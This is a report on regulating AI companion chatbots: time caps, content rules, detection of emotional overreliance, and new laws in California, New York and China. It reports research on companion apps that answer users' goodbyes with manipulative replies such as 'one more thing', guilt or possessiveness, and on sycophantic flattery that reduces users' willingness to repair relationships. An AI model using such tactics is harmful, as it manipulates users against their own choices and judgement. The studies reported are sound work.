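The most serious objection to hard limits is that a daily cap could end a conversation just after someone has mentioned suicide. A company could largely address this by letting the conversation continue long enough to give the user a crisis line and help them contact a person they trust. Some users would pretend to be in crisis to get more time, and a company should probably accept that. Unlimited time isn't necessarily safer for someone in distress, either. The Raines list ChatGPT's availability at any hour among the features they blame for their son's death.

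In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 cases in which companies changed, restricted or shut down an AI companion, including Character.AI's limits on teenagers. For 19 of these cases, they compared Reddit posts from the two weeks after the change with the trend over the previous 90 days. They used software to classify each post by whether it expressed anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts.

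On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterward. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that there may have been no change. For most types of change, the researchers included only cases in which users had visibly complained, which makes the average look worse. They also pooled shutdowns, model updates and usage limits, so we can't tell from their figures how Character.AI's teenagers reacted.

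Their comparisons between cases are more useful to a company planning a limit. When a change took away something that supported the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by 46% more than when it didn't. When companies offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations or temporary access to the old version, the odds of loneliness rose by 49% more. Nineteen cases are too few to separate these factors reliably, but the results support reducing access in steps and letting people keep their conversations.

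Do and colleagues found no clear sign that advance notice reduced the immediate reaction, but they cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an AI conversation made the loss feel smaller. A warning costs a company almost nothing, so it seems worth giving despite the mixed evidence.

### Losing useful help

Even people who cope well with a limit may lose something valuable. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers who studied young users argue that Character.AI's ban also ended creative, playful and emotionally expressive experiments. The ban cut off a teenager who was writing a fantasy story with three characters as well as one who couldn't stop talking to a virtual boyfriend.

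A company could limit only some uses, for instance by capping romantic role-play at 30 minutes a day but not homework or fiction. It would then have to classify what people talk about, which intrudes on their privacy and will produce mistakes because much fiction is romantic. A company could also give adults a default limit that they can raise after a day's delay. A housebound person would have to change one setting, and someone who wanted another hour at midnight would have to wait.

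### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. These notices often come alongside break reminders, but they are based on a different idea, that people will become less attached if they remember what they are talking to. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt this in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

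Their first argument is that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't a person. Many confide in it for that reason, because a person might judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken.

They also argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could hurt them. Someone who feels that the chatbot is their only support may feel even more alone after the reminder. In the worst case, the researchers warn, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. A young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their last message.

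The paper gives reasons for concern about reminders but doesn't measure how often they help or hurt. Its concerns also don't count against reminders for people who are confused about what they are talking to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on timing, since a notice is unlikely to upset anyone during a chat about recipes but might during a conversation about loneliness. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, adds that researchers need to find the best wording and test how reminders affect emotional dependence. A trial could randomly assign lonely users to a notice about the chatbot's nature, a plain suggestion to take a break, or neither. Until there is such a trial, companies have more reason to use the plain suggestion, which doesn't cast doubt on the relationship.

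### What a cap can do about short daily sessions

Most people don't use chatbots for long enough to reach a two-hour cap. The developer of OpenCharacter, another small companion platform, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. If that 1% averaged three and a half hours, limiting them to two hours would reduce total use by only 3%. The cap could be worthwhile if those users suffer most of the harm, as they may with lost sleep. It would not help someone who uses a chatbot for 20 minutes a day and is told each time that friends can't be trusted.

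A cap would affect that person only if it were shorter than 20 minutes a day, and whether it helped would depend on how well people recover between conversations. Suppose that every ten minutes of chat adds one unit of distrust, and that an ordinary day with other people removes up to 1.5 units. At 20 minutes a day, distrust grows by half a unit daily and reaches 90 units after six months, while at ten minutes a day it never builds up. But if the user sees nobody and so doesn't recover, a ten-minute cap only doubles the time distrust takes to reach any given level.

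Limiting the number of days might work better than limiting minutes. Two days off a week would cut this person's exposure by less than a third, but it would leave whole evenings free to call someone else. Longer breaks might also help by weakening habits built up over months, as the two weeks without ChatGPT may have done in the American trial.

Any of these limits would also take good advice away from someone who spends the same 20 minutes a day with a chatbot that encourages them to phone a friend.

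## Limits on what chatbots say

Limits on content aim to change harmful replies without restricting how long people who get good advice can use the chatbot. Companies have years of practice handling dangerous requests, but much less with replies whose main problem is the kind of relationship they encourage.

### One message, several safeguards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller would be dangerous. The user may be a parent with a curious toddler, a novelist, or someone planning an overdose.

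The company will have a written policy on how to treat such questions. OpenAI publishes its policy as the Model Spec. Developers then train the model to follow the policy, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, bases these rewards partly on feedback from people and partly on its own ideas about Claude's character. It also gives Claude standing instructions before each conversation.

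OpenAI uses a training method called safe completions, in which the model can give a partial or general answer that leaves out unsafe detail, rather than refusing outright. For example, it might warn the user not to exceed the dose on a medicine's packet and explain where to get urgent help, without naming a lethal amount.

A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, may also check the message. A classifier given only the painkiller question might well allow it, because many people ask it for innocent reasons. One given the whole conversation would have more evidence of risk if the user had written an hour earlier that their family would be better off without them.

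A user might make a remark that suggests suicide risk on Tuesday and ask about painkillers in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm rose by 39%. That could mean a rise from 40% to 56% or from 60% to 83%, so the figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT still responds unsafely.

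If a safeguard detects a crisis, the company can refer the user to people who can help. On Claude's website, a banner offers helplines from a network that covers more than 170 countries. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers and found that it offered crisis resources and did not back down when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact. If its software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person, and trained staff review the situation before any alert goes out.

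OpenAI has ChatGPT take extra care with under-18s over self-harm, romantic role-play and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude's website, and looks for signs of age in what users write.

### From forbidden topics to ways of relating

Companies now also have rules about how a chatbot should relate to people. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT should help a user think through a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it. That October, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It wants ChatGPT to respond well when someone seems attached to it at the expense of other relationships, their well-being or their obligations.

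These rules can cover flattery, claimed feelings, romance and discouraging people from seeking other help. All four are harder to define than a dangerous instruction. An expert who knows nothing about the user can check whether a reply explains how to make a poison. But "your essay is excellent" is flattery only if the essay is mediocre, and whether "you don't have to see him" is good advice depends on whether he is a violent ex-boyfriend or a kind brother.

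OpenAI's example of a good reply shows how unclear these limits are. A user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The reply encourages human company, but it also includes the line "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me", which is a claim to have a feeling. It ends with a question, which invites the user to keep chatting.

Experts disagree about such replies too. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. In OpenAI's automated test, 97% of the new model's replies on emotional reliance complied with the company's policy, up from 50%. That result is less impressive than it looks, because its value depends on how well the policy defines a good reply, and experts disagree about what a good reply is.

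Limits on sycophancy have similar problems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a classifier that checks whether Claude is willing to push back, keeps its position when challenged, praises ideas only as much as they deserve, and speaks frankly. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In conversations about relationships, Claude gets only the user's account. In those about spirituality, it isn't obvious whether agreeing with someone's beliefs is sycophantic or merely polite.

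Anthropic used the patterns it found to train newer models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. The two models also differed in other ways, so the new training may not account for the whole reduction.

Making a chatbot less flattering can also make it less warm. In an earlier test, Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which older versions might have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive. It also hadn't chosen the conversations for having gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction.

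A long record makes sycophancy easier to spot. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that a user called Brooks shared his transcript with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety lead. Adler concluded that more than 80% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks deserved to be flagged for behaviour such as excessive validation, unwavering agreement or telling him he was unique.

### Replies that keep people from leaving

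Some of what companion chatbots say directly affects how long people use them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, report the study of 1,200 goodbyes mentioned earlier. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read each reply and judged whether it was manipulative:

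| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions acted hurt, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user's arm. The audit can't show whether companies intended these tactics or the models learned them from training data.

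To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. They randomly assigned each person a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also worked, but less well.

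Despite the 14-fold figure mentioned earlier, even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half to chats. The researchers also ended every chat after ten more minutes, so the experiment can't show how often one more message leads to another hour of chatting.

People didn't seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established bond. It is still unknown whether it works better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

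Competition may not get rid of the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply. When other participants imagined receiving these replies, the possessive and needy ones made them much keener to stop using the app, but "one more thing" did not. A company could drop the replies that annoy people and keep the one that holds them longest. Users may have some defence, though. According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they sense that a reply is manipulative.

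Chatbots can use these tactics only when a user says goodbye, and many users just close the app. In three sets of real conversations, the share that included a goodbye ranged from 12% to 23%. If 37.4% of those goodbyes got a manipulative reply, about 4% to 9% of conversations would be affected. But goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones, so heavy users would probably encounter these replies most often.

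### Flattery and the wish to come back

Flattery may affect how often people return. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

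People whose chatbot approved of their behaviour were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the two experiments with imaginary conflicts, telling people that a reply came from an AI, or making it sound less human, did not protect them from the effect on their judgement.

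It isn't clear how much of this comes from flattery. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have preferred the flattering chatbot only because the other one was so harsh. The study had no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did include one, and people still became more willing to seek advice from the chatbot that affirmed them.

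Cheng and colleagues also asked people whether they would use the chatbot again but didn't track whether they did, and people who say they would return may not. The title's claim that sycophancy "promotes dependence" goes further than this evidence, because people can want to reuse something that seemed helpful without depending on it.

### When a content rule is also an exposure rule

A rule that a chatbot must accept a goodbye is a rule about content, because a filter could enforce it by reading only the user's last message and the reply. It is also a rule about exposure, because its purpose is to let people leave when they want to. Unlike a time cap, it doesn't interrupt anyone who wants to continue.

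Limits on flattery could work similarly if they make people less inclined to return to a chatbot for reassurance. Limits on warmth could too, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots left people more interested in AI companionship. OpenAI explicitly connects the two kinds of rule by committing to design ChatGPT's responses for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site".

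Such rules might not reduce total use. Manipulative replies to a goodbye lengthen a session, but the crudest ones also make people want to quit the app. Removing them could shorten each session but keep customers longer. A company could test this by randomly giving some users a companion that always accepts a goodbye, then comparing their total use and sleep with other users' over several months.

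Most older content rules have no such connection to exposure. For example, refusing to name a lethal dose may save a life but does little to change how long people use the chatbot.

### Can software detect unhealthy reliance?

If harm comes from a pattern of replies, a company needs a way to find it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tried to find such patterns in real conversations. They listed 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified, and separately listed 35 harms, such as loneliness or damage to a relationship. Keeping the lists separate let them ask how often reliance and harm occur together instead of assuming that they do.

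The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated, after removing histories that consisted only of role-play. At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but harm linked to the AI appeared in 10.5% (12 histories).

The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which could be as innocent as asking about its "life as a spy". The most frequent was sharing details of private life, which is a large part of what companion apps are for. Five histories contained 60.7% of the messages that showed reliance. Some of the harms are also debatable. One user said they hadn't realised how lonely they were until they talked to the chatbot. This counted as harm, although noticing loneliness may be the first step towards addressing it.

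OpenAI estimated a far lower rate among ChatGPT users, with 0.15% showing possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. The two figures don't conflict, because OpenAI counted signs that were more worrying, among people who mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three freely available language models could find the 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, at least one combination of model and instructions met the researchers' standard. No combination found any examples of the other two, feeling no need to talk to other people and returning compulsively, which are perhaps the closest of the 14 to displacement and dependence. These two were also the rarest, with five examples and one respectively, so the failure may be weak evidence of how well software could detect them with more data.

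The successful results may be too optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations for each behaviour. They also made the behaviours much more common in the test than in real life, with one positive example for every four negative ones. A detector that found 90% of the genuine cases in such a test, with 90% of its alarms correct, would wrongly flag 2.5% of innocent messages. Letting the AI judge one's feelings appeared in about 0.7% of users' messages, so among 10,000 real messages the detector would catch 63 of the 70 genuine cases but also flag about 248 innocent ones. Four out of five alarms would be false. That proportion might be lower in practice, since the researchers deliberately made half of the innocent examples hard to distinguish from genuine cases.

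The data also provide little evidence about long-term change. Of the 63 people whose histories had usable dates, half had histories covering a few hours or less. Even with a perfect detector of worrying messages, researchers would need a longer record to tell whether someone was becoming more reliant or had just had a bad evening.

### The costs of stricter rules

False alarms are rare when the rule concerns an obviously dangerous request. In Anthropic's tests of single messages about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests. False alarms would be far more common for signs of reliance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. If four out of five alarms are false, a company could still have the chatbot ask what the user thinks before giving its own opinion, but the company could not justify locking the user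 out.

A more serious worry is that a cautious chatbot will abandon people in distress. Partnership on AI (2026) says millions of people rely on these systems as their main or only source of mental health support. One user Nguyen and colleagues studied became more upset after a chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. Anthropic also found people who said they used Claude because they couldn't get or pay for a professional.

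These cases are a good reason not to end the conversation or repeat the same referral, but they don't justify dropping the rules. A chatbot can refuse to describe a method of suicide and still listen, ask whether the person is safe, and suggest contacting a free helpline or a friend. For someone who can't afford therapy, that is more useful than being told again to find a therapist.

Privacy is harder to protect because finding a pattern requires keeping a record. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for a short time and uses them only for risks of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistake could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in a later chat. Extending the system to emotional reliance would mean keeping notes on many more people for much longer. A company could also use a list of lonely, trusting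 users to sell them more companionship, which is why Nguyen and colleagues warn against using such records to increase engagement. Companies could reduce the risk by analysing conversations on the user's device and letting the user see and delete the results.

Finally, adults may want a warm companion. Someone who finds a flirtatious chatbot comforting, knows that it is software and still sees their friends has made a choice that a company should respect. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of overreliance includes a view about how people should seek support and intimacy, which may be unfair to those with few other options.

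This is a strong argument against banning romance or affection for adults, but a weak one against banning manipulative goodbyes, since the user has already chosen to leave. Flattery falls in between. People can choose to be flattered, but Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Many apparently thought they were getting an honest opinion. A company could let adults switch on a more affectionate or encouraging style, as long as the chatbot still gave a straight answer when they asked for one and said goodbye when they wanted to leave.

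## How recent laws combine time limits and content rules

Most recent chatbot laws contain rules about what a chatbot may say, and some add limits on time or memory. The mixture varies a lot between California, New York and China:

| Law | Time | Content | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Crisis protocol for everyone, limits on sexual material for known minors | No rule |
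| California SB 1119 (2026) | Default caps for minors of one hour a session and two hours a day | No simulated romance, excessive praise or encouragement of emotional reliance | Off by default for minors |
| New York S9051B (2026) | No cap | Bars a long list of features for minors | No use of personal details from earlier sessions |
| China's interim measures (2026) | Two-hour reminders, and time limits for minors | No virtual partners for minors, no inducing of dependence | Users can delete their history |

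### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and it passed the state Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Legislative staff and the industry group TechNet both read that definition as including general assistants such as ChatGPT, the kind of chatbot most people use for company.

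The final text of *SB 1119*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires companies from 1 July 2027 to limit under-18s by default to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day, and to turn off push notifications by default. These clauses fit the exposure-based model because they apply whatever the chatbot says. Only a parent with a linked account can loosen or tighten the settings, so a 17-year-old whose parents never set up an account has to keep the defaults.

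The daily cap covers all the chatbots one company controls, but not those of other companies. The law doesn't define a session or say how long a break must last, so a company might let a child start the second hour a minute after the first. The law also sets no curfew, so if the allowance resets at midnight, a 15-year-old could chat from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. with only brief interruptions.

The content clauses require "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from sending a child dangerous messages, such as ones that encourage self-harm or disordered eating. The same duty covers the chatbot's relationship with the child. It must not simulate romantic interest, claim to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, encourage reliance on it for emotional support, or give praise out of proportion to the context. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, a single overly flattering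 reply doesn't automatically break it.

A few of the content clauses are meant to limit exposure. A chatbot must not discourage a child from taking breaks, suggest that the child needs to return frequently, or encourage the child to hide their use. The manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps would probably count as discouraging a break.

Memory falls between the two models because it changes what the chatbot says and also lets a relationship continue across sessions. The law requires memory to be off by default, except for information needed to keep the child safe. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may leave memory on if it has effective controls against "degradation" of its safety measures. These controls could stop the chatbot from building on earlier conversations about risky topics, or limit the length of conversations. The lawmakers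 evidently accepted that a chatbot can become less safe as conversation history builds up. However, there is little evidence that memory itself does harm. In the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, it had mostly no effect, although the participants were adults.

### A reminder that disappears too early

SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). SB 1119 deletes that requirement with no delayed start date, so the deletion would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 1119's new caps and notices don't start until 1 July. On a literal reading, neither law will require break reminders for children in the first six months of 2027.

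The same deletion removes SB 243's duty to tell known minors that they are talking to AI, and its rule against producing sexually explicit images for them. It leaves in place the duties to have a suicide protocol and to notify anyone who might reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human.

The gap looks accidental. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of the June version, includes TechNet's complaint that companies would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules about notices, crises and sexual material. The staff suggested aligning the two sets. Deleting the older rules removed much of the overlap, but nobody matched the dates. The practical effect may be small, since companies have already built the reminders and can leave them on.

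### The engagement rule that California dropped

SB 243 was once much closer to the exposure-based model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the July 2025 version required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The staff's example was an unsolicited message like "I miss you". Unpredictable rewards give users a reason to keep checking, as slot machines do, because the next one might come at any moment.

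Lawmakers removed this rule and the provision for independent audits before the final vote. They also narrowed the three-hour notice, which in the July version would have reminded every user that the chatbot was artificial. The final notice goes only to known minors and also advises them to take a break.

SB 1119 brings back part of what they dropped, through its rules on breaks, frequent returns and notifications. It still doesn't ban unpredictable rewards, although the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for such a ban for children. A companion that only sometimes unlocks a new picture could therefore remain legal, provided it doesn't press the child to spend money or come back.

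### New York's longer list

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026. It lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer to minors. Several resemble those barred in California, such as encouraging self-harm or secrecy. New York's law goes further than California's by barring any flattery or sycophancy, not just excessive praise. It also bars a chatbot from presenting anything as its personal opinion, even if the child asks for one, or suggesting that it is a fictional human character. Parents can't switch these features back on.

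New York's law doesn't limit hours, but it could still reduce them. If a 15-year-old spends three hours a night in role-play with a vampire hunter, California's default cap would cut that to two. New York's rule against human characters would end the role-play, and the teenager might not stay up to talk to a plain assistant instead.

New York's law also comes closer than California's to dealing with harm that builds up over short sessions. California's caps never apply if a chatbot tells a teenager for 20 minutes a day that friends can't be trusted. New York bars a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-isolate and from using "matters personal to the user" from any earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. The chatbot couldn't bring up last week's quarrel unless the teenager mentioned it again. It could still offer the same mild confirmation every evening, such as "that sounds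 hurtful," and it is hard to predict whether that would count as sycophancy.

The memory rule's lack of a safety exception is worrying because the rule covers information about the user's mental health. OpenAI's safety summaries let ChatGPT connect a suicidal remark on Tuesday with a question about painkillers on Thursday. Read literally, New York's law may forbid that connection for a 16-year-old, while California's exception allows it. New York's attorney general can write regulations, and this gap would be a good subject for them.

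The main objection to the list is its breadth. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A history app that lets pupils question Abraham Lincoln might be illegal. The Business Council of New York State warned that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, because he similarly feared it could lead to a total ban.

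The text gives a start date of 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that one news report gave 1 June instead and that an approval memo might change the date.

### Twelve other state laws, and China

Before either of these 2026 laws was signed, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, including California's SB 243 and an earlier New York law. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found that all 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to refer them to help if they express suicidal thoughts. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring companies to block sexual content, prevent emotional manipulation, and give parents tools to manage privacy and screen time.

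The extra protections also generally restrict attempts to maximise engagement, such as offering points or rewards. California dropped this kind of rule in 2025, but it has become fairly common elsewhere. Tobey and colleagues do not list a fixed limit on hours among the common terms, and most states seem to have left that choice to parents.

China's government published its final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. The rules apply to services that imitate a person and provide ongoing emotional interaction, but not to work assistants, customer service or educational tools. These exclusions avoid capping a student's time on homework help, but they may miss someone who confides in a work assistant.

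Chinese providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and must put them in a "minor mode" with limits on use. For users of any age, providers must not induce emotional dependence or damage real relationships by excessively catering to users. They must also end the conversation promptly when a user asks to leave, so a chatbot may not respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking.

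The time reminder seems to have changed between China's draft and final rules, judging by two accounts of them. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes an unconditional prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. According to Latham & Watkins' summary of the final version, providers must show a reminder for every two consecutive hours of use when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. If that summary is right, the rule fits the combined model, in which harm depends on the user's state as well as on time. Contented heavy users would not see the reminders, but providers would have to detect dependence, which software still does badly.

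### Where one, two and three hours came from

Neither of the Assembly committee's analyses gives a reason for its figures. The 2025 analysis cites an estimate that Character.AI users spend about two hours a day on the site. An average user who spent that time in one sitting would not see a three-hour reminder.

The 2026 analysis describes lawsuits over deaths, a letter from 42 state attorneys general, and the research by Cheng and colleagues on flattery. Most of this concerns what chatbots say. The analysis also quotes a report by Minnesota's attorney general that these products can be "extremely addictive", but it doesn't explain why the limit should be one hour per session or two hours per day.

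Lawmakers may have borrowed the two-hour figure. Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours a day in October 2025, and China's draft used two hours that December. But the Chinese limit is for continuous use and California's is a daily total, so neither is evidence for the other.

TechNet argued that the caps may suit some products but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. It also pointed out that under SB 1119, each company must assess the risks of its own chatbot, but the same limits apply to all of them whatever the assessment finds. The first criticism is strong, because the caps count an hour of algebra the same as an hour of confiding. The second is weaker, because companies profit from use and so have a reason to find long sessions safe.

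A legislature often has to choose a number without good evidence, as it does with the voting age. No randomised trial has compared one hour a day with two, so lawmakers had none to cite. A default limit also needs less evidence than a fixed one, because a family can change it if it is wrong. This defence doesn't hold for teenagers whose parents won't set up an account.

California has made it harder to check whether its figures are sound. The June version of SB 1119 would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data and required companies to consider evidence from actual use in their risk assessments, but the final version omits both provisions. Companies need to publish only a high-level summary of each audit, and the first audits of existing chatbots aren't due until 2029.

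### Free speech

American courts call a law "content-based" if it treats speech differently because of what it expresses. Under the First Amendment, such a law usually has to survive strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A ban on simulated romance is content-based. A two-hour cap applies to every topic, so courts would probably use a more lenient test, even though the cap cuts off far more speech that nobody objects to.

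Some opponents want strict scrutiny for engagement rules too. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this argument about the dropped rule on rewards. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what all users, especially adults, could experience. It accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but objected to the suicide protocol, arguing that companies couldn't tell what would count as adequate.

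Vagueness is a bigger problem for content rules than for time caps, because anyone can check whether a timer stopped at 60 minutes. The June version of SB 1119 banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined partly as replies that served to increase engagement and undermined the user's autonomy. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this subjective and asked for rules about specific conduct. The final version bans praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which drops the link to engagement but still requires a judgement. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge sensitive replies, the clinicians disagreed with each other roughly a quarter of the time.

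The coalition also argued that the rule against discouraging breaks could prohibit harmless replies. If a child asks whether to stop studying and the chatbot suggests finishing the last problem first, it has arguably discouraged a break.

The committee's staff replied that a chatbot has no right to free speech. They cited the law professor Cass Sunstein, who compares AI to a toaster in this respect, and a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices itself. The staff argued that a chatbot generates its replies one word at a time, so the replies aren't a message that a person decided to send.

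This reply is weaker than it looks. Sunstein also says that restricting AI's speech might violate the rights of human beings, including the people who read it. The staff also quote scholars who think a model's output may well carry human ideas when individuals or small groups outside the AI companies have carefully shaped it to express their own views. AI companies might make the same argument about themselves, since they now write detailed policies on how a chatbot should talk and train it to follow them. The staff add that the bill mostly covers "abhorrent content" for which a human adult would probably face legal liability. That is true of encouraging a child's suicide, but not of overpraising a child's drawing, which is legal for adults.

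Courts have barely begun to settle whether a state can restrict every chatbot conversation with a minor in advance. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued Character.AI after he became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge rejected the company's First Amendment defence and let the case proceed on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed that decision. The case also concerned compensation for one death rather than a state's power to impose advance restrictions.

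In September 2025, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted that courts had blocked two earlier California laws while litigation continued. One restricted addictive feeds, and the other set design rules for online services that children use. The addictive-feeds law is more like a time cap, because it also targets how a product holds attention.

States can also use older consumer protection laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under theirs in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Bot Mutiny had found no court decision or enforcement action under New York's new law by 30 October, two days after Hochul signed it.

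### Checking ages

Any rule that protects only minors requires companies to know who is a minor. TechNet objected in 2025 that age verification is costly and intrudes on privacy. SB 243 avoided most of the problem by covering only users a company knows are minors, but that gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

SB 1119 relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device. Under a separate California law, parents can set a child's age bracket on a phone or computer, which then sends the bracket to apps without identifying the child. This method protects privacy better than asking everyone to upload a passport, but it fails if a child borrows a parent's laptop or uses an old phone that nobody has set up for them.

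A California company can instead skip the age check and apply the child protections to every user. It may then change the default settings only if it actually knows the user is an adult. A housebound adult who benefits from three hours a day could therefore face a two-hour cap until they prove their age.

New York requires companies to check users' ages before offering any of the barred features. Companies can accept a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one method of checking, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. An adult who refuses the check gets a chatbot that can't play a human character, offer an opinion or remember their illness.

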